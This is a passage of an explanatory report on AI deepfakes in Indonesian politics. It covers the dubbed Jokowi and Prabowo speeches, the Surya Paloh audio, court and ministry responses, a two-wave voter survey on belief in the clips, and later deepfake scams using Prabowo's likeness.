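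These changes make it harder to prosecute someone for a clip like the Mandarin speech. They arguably leave a gap, because a convincing fake could change votes just before an election without anyone rioting or losing money. Soon after the clip spread, Endang called for tougher enforcement, arguing that deterrence was essential. He compared AI to a knife, which is useful or dangerous depending on who holds it, and wanted the government to regulate the people who misuse it, since nobody could stop its development.

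The students' objection is stronger for political video. A broad ban on false clips of politicians could apply to the people who made Jokowi sing love songs, or to a viewer who shared the Mandarin speech because he believed it. The government would also be enforcing the ban when the president was the target. Heavier sentences would have made little difference to the Mandarin clip, because nobody has publicly identified whoever was responsible. Requiring labels on AI-made material would interfere less with satire, although an anonymous uploader could ignore that rule too.

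### Rules for the 2029 election

Gugum Ridho Putra, an Indonesian lawyer and voter, asked the Constitutional Court to bar candidates from campaigning with pictures or voices that AI had heavily altered, or at least to make them disclose the alteration. The court agreed in part on 2 January 2025. Candidates' photographs must now be original and recent, without excessive editing or manipulation by AI, according to the court's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025). The judges reasoned that misleading pictures make it harder for voters to choose well.

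The ruling covers photographs and images but not voices. The judges declined to add the disclosure rule because that would have meant writing new law, and suggested that parliament consider it when it revises the election law. They did not define "excessively", so election officials must decide how much smoothing of a candidate's skin is too much. The ruling applies only to how candidates present themselves, so it would not cover an anonymous user dubbing a president who was not standing, as happened in 2023.

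Hadi and Gandryani (2025), writing in the Indonesian parliament's law journal, found that no rules specifically governed the use of AI in elections. They proposed new regulations on which the General Elections Commission and Bawaslu, the election supervisory agency, could base technical rules and ethical guidelines.

The communications ministry still relies mainly on the ITE Law. In July 2026, Nezar described a strategy of more intensive content moderation under that law, along with public tools for checking where a picture or video came from and whether AI made it. Antara News' *Ministry prepares strategy to combat algorithmic disinformation* (2026) quoted him as saying that the ministry respected free expression so long as it did not lead to slander, disinformation or hate speech. Kominfo had classed the Mandarin clip as disinformation, which is a wider category than the offences in the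 table.

In October 2026, the ministry called on platforms to be more open about their algorithms and use of AI, and one of its directors urged people to check AI-generated content against reliable sources (Antara News, *Govt stresses need to verify social media information, check accuracy*, 2026). Both were appeals, much like the advice Semuel gave in 2023. Antara News has also reported that the government was preparing a bill against disinformation and foreign propaganda. The status of a planned presidential regulation on AI is unconfirmed, and the ministry did not cite one in the July strategy or the October statements.

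In September, Wisesa (2026) reported in *Pemilu 2029 Rawan Deepfake, Bawaslu Bekali Jajaran Pengawasan AI* that Bawaslu was preparing its election supervisors to understand how AI works and how they might use it themselves. Lolly Suhenty, a Bawaslu member, said that supervising AI content would also require clear regulation. On 30 November 2026, the agency presented the method for its election vulnerability index, which assesses where an election is most at risk. Habibie (2026) reported in *Bukan Sekadar Medsos, Bawaslu Bidik AI dan Ekosistem Digital untuk Pemilu 2029* that AI and the wider digital environment are among the agency's concerns for 2029.

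## Other deepfakes of the 2024 campaign, and how many voters believed them

Several other political deepfakes followed the Mandarin speech before the February vote. Rayda (2024), in *Indonesia Elections 2024*, a report for Channel News Asia, called the speech the earliest piece of politically charged AI disinformation connected with this election. Rayda also described how it started in more detail than Kominfo or Tempo had in October. According to Rayda, the clip of one minute and 20 seconds appeared on YouTube and was removed immediately, but copies spread on messaging services, particularly among critics who wanted to portray Jokowi as pro-China. Rayda gave no source for this and did not say who removed the video, so the account is hard to check.

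### Clips that flattered a candidate

By 9 November 2023, a video on TikTok showed Prabowo speaking Arabic, with a caption saying he could speak the language even without AI editing. He had actually been speaking Indonesian, at the opening of a symposium on geopolitics at the defence ministry on 2 November. The news site Kompas traced the footage to the symposium, and Kominfo repeated its finding on 9 November, according to Diskominfo Jateng's *09 November 2023 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2023). This time Kominfo labelled the clip *hoaks* and called it an AI manipulation, without the word "suspected". Whoever wrote the caption had anticipated doubts about AI, which suggests an attempt to deceive, though the line could also be a joke.

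A deepfake of Anies speaking Arabic appeared around the same time. AFP reported that it drew more than two million views and comments calling him "really smart", although he does not speak the language. Nobody has publicly identified the maker of either clip.

Nuurianti Jalli, who studies disinformation in South-East Asia, told The Conversation that people in a Muslim-majority country see fluent Arabic as a good sign in a leader. Mandarin could have the opposite effect. Monash University's *Deepfakes, Trolls, and Cybertroopers* mentions a deepfake of a presidential candidate speaking Chinese, which "would suggest a close alliance with China". The candidate may be Prabowo, since Tempo checked a clip of him speaking Arabic and Mandarin, or this may be a loose reference to Jokowi.

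### The recording of Surya Paloh

The best-known attack of the campaign was an audio recording. In January 2024 social media users shared a video in which Surya Paloh, chairman of the National Democratic Party (Nasdem), seemed to scold Anies, whom his party supported, for always being at the bottom of the polls and giving the party leaders a headache. A voice like Anies's replied that he had done his best. At a rally in Yogyakarta on 23 January, Anies warned that AI could now produce realistic sound and pictures.

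The evidence that this recording is fake is weaker than the evidence for the dubbed speeches, because an invented conversation has no original for fact-checkers to find. Rayda cited unnamed experts who thought the voices were similar but the wording, pronunciation and phrasing were unnatural. *The Spread of Hoax News Increases During the 2024 Election* (Fajriansyah, 2024) reports that Septiaji Eko Nugroho, who chairs the fact-checking network Mafindo, said in May 2024 that the technology for checking AI audio gave only 70 percent confidence. The maker is unknown, and all three presidential campaigns denied using AI to spread disinformation.

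### AI that campaigners used openly

Erwin Aksa, deputy chairman of the Golkar party, posted the Suharto video in early January 2024. *Spread of deepfakes in Indonesia highlights need for effective regulation* (Baharudin, 2024) dates the post to 7 January and reports 4.2 million views within five days. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* cites an Indonesian news report that Golkar made the video.

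In the three-minute clip, a simulated Suharto asks people to elect Golkar's legislative candidates. Suharto had founded the party and ruled through it, and in 2024 it supported Prabowo. Chen reported for CNN that Erwin called the video a reminder of how important people's votes were.

Since Suharto had died in 2008, much of the criticism was about whether a party should use a dead man's face and voice. Gugum Ridho Putra, the lawyer who later won the partial ruling on candidates' photographs, warned BenarNews that campaigners could use AI to mislead voters. The General Elections Commission had no rules on AI in campaigning, and RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, called the commission's stance "hands-off".

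Prabowo's team used AI to draw the 72-year-old former general as a chubby cartoon, nicknamed *gemoy* ("adorable"), for posters, T-shirts and television advertisements. The cartoon is not a deepfake in the usual sense, because nobody would mistake it for a record of something he did. Thai PBS World's *Indonesia CSOs fight deep fake elections* reported that the Golkar and Prabowo teams both defended their AI makeovers as harmless.

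The cartoon may still have influenced more people than any fake speech. Ika Ningtyas, Tempo's fact-checking coordinator, told Rappler that candidates' efforts to shape their own images had overshadowed the disinformation and hate speech typical of earlier elections. But Ismail Fahmi, a social media analyst, told Rayda that enthusiasm for the cartoon fell sharply once people saw Prabowo angry in the debates. Prabowo won by a landslide anyway, but his win does not show how much the cartoon helped.

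Ganjar's supporters made AI pictures of him in fashionable clothes, and both his team and Prabowo's offered chatbots that imitated their candidate. When Ismail asked one of the chatbots about the seventh principle of Pancasila, the state ideology, it made up a sixth and a seventh, although Pancasila has only five.

### How common deepfakes were among election hoaxes

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI-made hoaxes from the campaign, but Mafindo counted hoaxes overall. It found 2,330 in 2023, of which 1,292 were political, twice as many as in 2019. It found another 347 in January 2024, including 214 political ones, according to Rumah Pemilu's *Disinformation Turbulence Ahead of the 2024 Elections* (2024).

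Reporters individually described about half a dozen deepfakes. Ten times that number would still be only about 4 percent of the 1,506 political hoaxes in those 13 months. AFP reported that this was Indonesia's first election with deepfakes, and a Mafindo co-founder said his team had seen none in early 2023.

A few clips can still reach a large audience. AFP found that Indonesian deepfakes drew more than seven million views on TikTok between October and early February, although one person can account for many views. Arab News' *Dance moves and deepfakes* (2024) cites a January poll in which TikTok was Indonesians' second most-used source of political information, after television.

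Unlike Mafindo's count, the government's was lower than in 2019. A member of the elections commission told AFP that the government had recorded 204 misinformation issues before this vote, compared with 714 in 2019. The two counts probably differ in what they include and which months they cover. Septiaji thought the 2019 hoaxes had divided people more, even though Mafindo had counted fewer of them.

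Fake praise was also common without AI. Mafindo counted 206 hoaxes favourable to Anies and 116 unfavourable ones, so the Arabic clip fits a wider pattern. For Prabowo, it counted more unfavourable hoaxes (66) than favourable ones (28).

Fact-checkers already couldn't keep up with cheap videos made without AI. Septiaji said they could check 400 to 500 stories a month, while a single account could produce four or five videos a day. On voting day alone, a coalition of 131 media outlets found 56 hoaxes, according to Tempo's *CekFakta.com Coalition Records 56 Hoaxes During Election Day* (2024).

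Uses of AI not meant to deceive were also common outside Indonesia. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024 and classed half as not deceptive.

### Who had seen the clips, and who believed them

The best evidence on whether voters believed the deepfakes comes from a survey by ISEAS, the Singapore research institute, and the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia. *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024) describes how interviewers questioned 2,020 eligible voters face to face in each of two waves. The first ran from 17 to 27 November 2023, just before the official campaign, and the second from 2 to 9 February 2024, just before the vote. In total, 1,919 people took part in both waves. The sample covered 34 provinces and matched the population on characteristics such as age, religion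 and ethnicity.

In the second wave, interviewers played the Paloh video and the clip of Prabowo speaking Arabic. They asked everyone whether they had seen each one before and whether they thought the event it showed had really happened.

| Answer, as a share of all respondents | Paloh scolding Anies | Prabowo speaking Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen or heard it before | 23.2% | 18.6% |
| Believed it really happened | 17.6% | 28.2% |
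| Doubtful | 68.4% | 60.4% |
| Did not know or did not answer | 14.0% | 11.4% |

More people believed the Arabic clip than had seen it before because the interviewers showed it to everyone. Even if everyone who had already seen the clip believed it, at least 9.6 percent of respondents must have believed it on first seeing it in the interview. The belief figures therefore measure how convincing the clips were to people who watched them, not how many Indonesians believed them during the campaign. That number was probably lower, since most had never come across the clips.

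The share of respondents who said they had seen the Paloh video is striking because the clip was only about two weeks old. But some may have seen it in a news report that called it fake, and others may have misremembered.

Interviewers also asked about the Suharto video. In Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jalli and Wihardja reported that 14.5 percent of respondents thought the speech was authentic. Some of them may have taken it for old footage.

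Jalli and Wihardja also wrote that 60 to 75 percent of respondents could identify the deepfakes, but this overstates the result. These respondents chose the answer "doubtful", which is weaker than recognising a fake. The published results also include no genuine clip for comparison, so a person who doubts every political video would be counted as able to identify deepfakes.

### Selective belief

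Muhtadi and Wihardja wanted to know whether people judged the clips according to which candidate they helped or hurt, a habit known as selective belief. In November, respondents had rated how likely they were to vote for each pair, from 0 to 10. Prabowo and Gibran averaged 6.79, Ganjar and Mahfud 5.61, and Anies and Muhaimin 5.39. The researchers tested whether those ratings predicted belief in February, using logistic regression. In simplified form, the model is:

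ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + *a*·Anies + *b*·Prabowo + *c*·Ganjar + controls

Here *p* is the probability that someone believes a clip, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds. Each name stands for the respondent's rating of that pair. The controls are age, gender, income, education and religion. The odds ratio for Anies is *e* to the power of *a*. Each extra point of support for him multiplies the odds by this number. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means his supporters were less likely to believe the clip.

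Suppose the ratio were 0.95 and someone had a 20 percent chance of believing the clip, which is odds of 0.25. One more point of support for Anies would lower the odds to 0.2375, or a chance of about 19 percent. Ten more points, instead of one, would lower the chance from 20 percent to about 13 percent. A ratio close to 1 can therefore mean a substantial difference between a firm opponent and a firm supporter.

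People more inclined to vote for Anies were less likely to believe the Paloh video, a result that was statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level. People inclined towards Anies or Ganjar were less likely to believe the Arabic clip, but this result was significant only at the 85 percent level. If there were no real association, a result that strong could still occur by chance up to 15 times in 100. Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, Prabowo's supporters were neither more nor less likely to believe the flattering clip of their own candidate.

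There was also little evidence that people mostly saw clips favouring their side. Support for a candidate did not significantly predict who had seen the Paloh video. Ganjar's supporters were less likely to have seen the Arabic clip, perhaps because they were outside the online circles where content for Muslim voters spread. Internet users were more likely to have seen both clips but no more likely to believe them. People with at least an upper secondary education were less likely to believe either clip than those who had not finished primary school.

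Measuring support before belief was meant to rule out the possibility that a clip had changed how people planned to vote. This works for the Paloh video, which appeared in January, but less well for the Arabic clip, because Kominfo had listed it on 9 November, eight days before the first interviews.

When the researchers used the February ratings instead, the associations became stronger, and Prabowo's supporters were now more likely to believe the Arabic clip. But respondents gave those ratings in the same wave of interviews, long after many had first seen the clip, so this analysis is worse at showing whether support led to belief or the reverse.

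Loyalty may explain why Anies's supporters were doubtful, but they may also have known better than other voters how he and Paloh talk, or heard his warning about AI on 23 January. Their doubts were correct, and the survey cannot show whether they came from loyalty or from being well informed.

### The same test on claims made without AI

The survey also covered seven political claims that did not involve AI. Muhtadi and Wihardja classed three as disinformation, meaning fact-checkers had shown them to be false. They classed the other four as propaganda, meaning people used them against an opponent but they were not necessarily false. "Supporters" in the table means people more inclined to vote for that candidate.

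| Claim | Type | More likely to believe | Less likely to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anies received money from a phone-tower corruption case | Disinformation | | Anies supporters |
| Gibran bought a fake Australian degree with state money | Disinformation | Anies supporters | |
| The Indonesian Communist Party prepared Ganjar to be president | Disinformation | | Ganjar supporters |
| Anies is the father of identity politics and close to radical Islamic groups | Propaganda | | Anies supporters |
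| Nepotism influenced the court ruling that let Gibran run | Propaganda | Anies supporters | Prabowo supporters |
| Ganjar would be Megawati's puppet | Propaganda | Anies supporters | Ganjar supporters |
| Organised fraud was helping Prabowo win in one round | Propaganda | Anies supporters | |

The corruption claim shows that a partisan falsehood needs little technology. A TikTok video linked Anies to a scandal over Kominfo's own phone-tower project, and the ministry labelled it *hoaks* in Diskominfo Jateng's *06 Januari 2024 Isu Hoaks Harian* (2024). The nepotism claim was much better known than either deepfake. Forty-eight percent of respondents had heard it and 31 percent believed it.

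Support for a candidate significantly predicted belief in all seven claims, but in only one of the two deepfakes in the main analysis. Muhtadi and Wihardja suggested that the deepfakes were still too crude to divide people as strongly. The content may matter as much, since people are more likely to take sides over an accusation of fraud than over the idea that Prabowo knows Arabic. Interviewers also warned respondents that some of these claims were fake, which makes a direct comparison difficult. The researchers concluded that deepfakes "could be as polarising" as other disinformation, but their results show a weaker pattern for deepfakes.

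The survey did not test the Mandarin clip of Jokowi. The Arabic clip is the closest match, because its maker also dubbed a real speech. But its figure of 28.2 percent is a poor estimate for the Jokowi clip, because Arabic and Mandarin have very different political meanings in Indonesia and Jokowi was not a candidate. The researchers also did not measure whether either clip changed anyone's vote. Jalli and Wihardja called the effect on votes "uncertain".

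### From campaign clips to fraud

After the election, people used the same methods to make money. One video seemed to show Anies promoting an online game after his defeat. In *Did Anies Baswedan claim to have become an online gamer*, Black Dot Research traced the footage to a Nasdem event in November 2022 and noticed artificial mouth movements. In October 2024, the month Prabowo became president, a video of him advertising watches at 99,000 rupiah (about $6) had more than 1.6 million views. In *Penipuan Video Presiden Prabowo Promosikan Produk Jam Tangan* (2024), TurnBackHoax matched it to a speech he gave to a Muslim organisation that April, and a detection program identified the audio as AI-made.

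A larger fraud offered government aid. In an Instagram clip from November 2024, Prabowo seemed to ask viewers what they needed. People who replied on WhatsApp had to pay an "administrative fee" of 250,000 to one million rupiah ($15 to $60) for aid that never came. *Indonesians swindled by scams using President Prabowo deepfakes* (La Batu and Adhi, AFP, 2025) reported that the scheme had victims in 20 provinces. Police arrested a suspect who had taken 65 million rupiah, or the fees of 65 to 260 victims if each paid once. They also detained someone over another deepfake scam.

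The videos continued after the arrests. AFP found at least 22 TikTok accounts promoting the same fraud, including one whose fake video of Prabowo had 7.5 million views. Unlike the campaign clips, these videos caused losses that police could count. The people they deceived needed money and had no political reason to believe them.

### Disputed audio and later political fakes

During the November 2024 race for governor of Central Java, a recording circulated in which a voice like Jokowi's said that the candidate Ahmad Luthfi would join Prabowo's cabinet if he won, and that Jokowi's youngest son, Kaesang Pangarep, would then become governor. Antara's *Rekaman suara mirip Jokowi terkait Ahmad Luthfi dipastikan hoaks* reported a denial by Jokowi's aide that the voice was Jokowi's. Provisional results already had Luthfi ahead by then. The aide did not mention AI or offer any technical evidence.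 A denial from the former president's own staff is not enough to establish that the recording is fake, and if it is fake, the voice could be an AI clone or a human impersonator.

In August 2025 a video seemed to show the finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, calling teachers a burden on the state. It caused public outrage despite official denials, according to the OECD's *Deepfake Video Falsely Portrays Indonesian Finance Minister, Spreads Misinformation* (2025). Looters ransacked her house on 31 August, during nationwide protests, and Prabowo replaced her on 8 September. The video may have added to the anger, but the protesters had other grievances, including lawmakers' allowances, and nobody has shown that it led to the looting or her replacement.

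By 2026, politicians were going to the police over such clips. The minister for villages, Yandri Susanto, filed a complaint against 73 social media accounts on 29 July over a deepfake in which he seemed to say village shops would close once new state-backed cooperatives opened. Shangbao Indonesia (2026), a Mandarin-language newspaper, reported that his representatives returned to the police on 13 August to ask about progress. An adviser said Yandri had complained as a private person, not as a minister.

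Police in Cimahi, West Java, arrested a man over an AI-manipulated video of Prabowo, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Manipulated Video of President Prabowo Leads to Arrest in Cimahi* (2026). The man faced charges of identity theft and spreading misinformation. The OECD entry's summary is AI-generated and does not describe what Prabowo seemed to say in the video.
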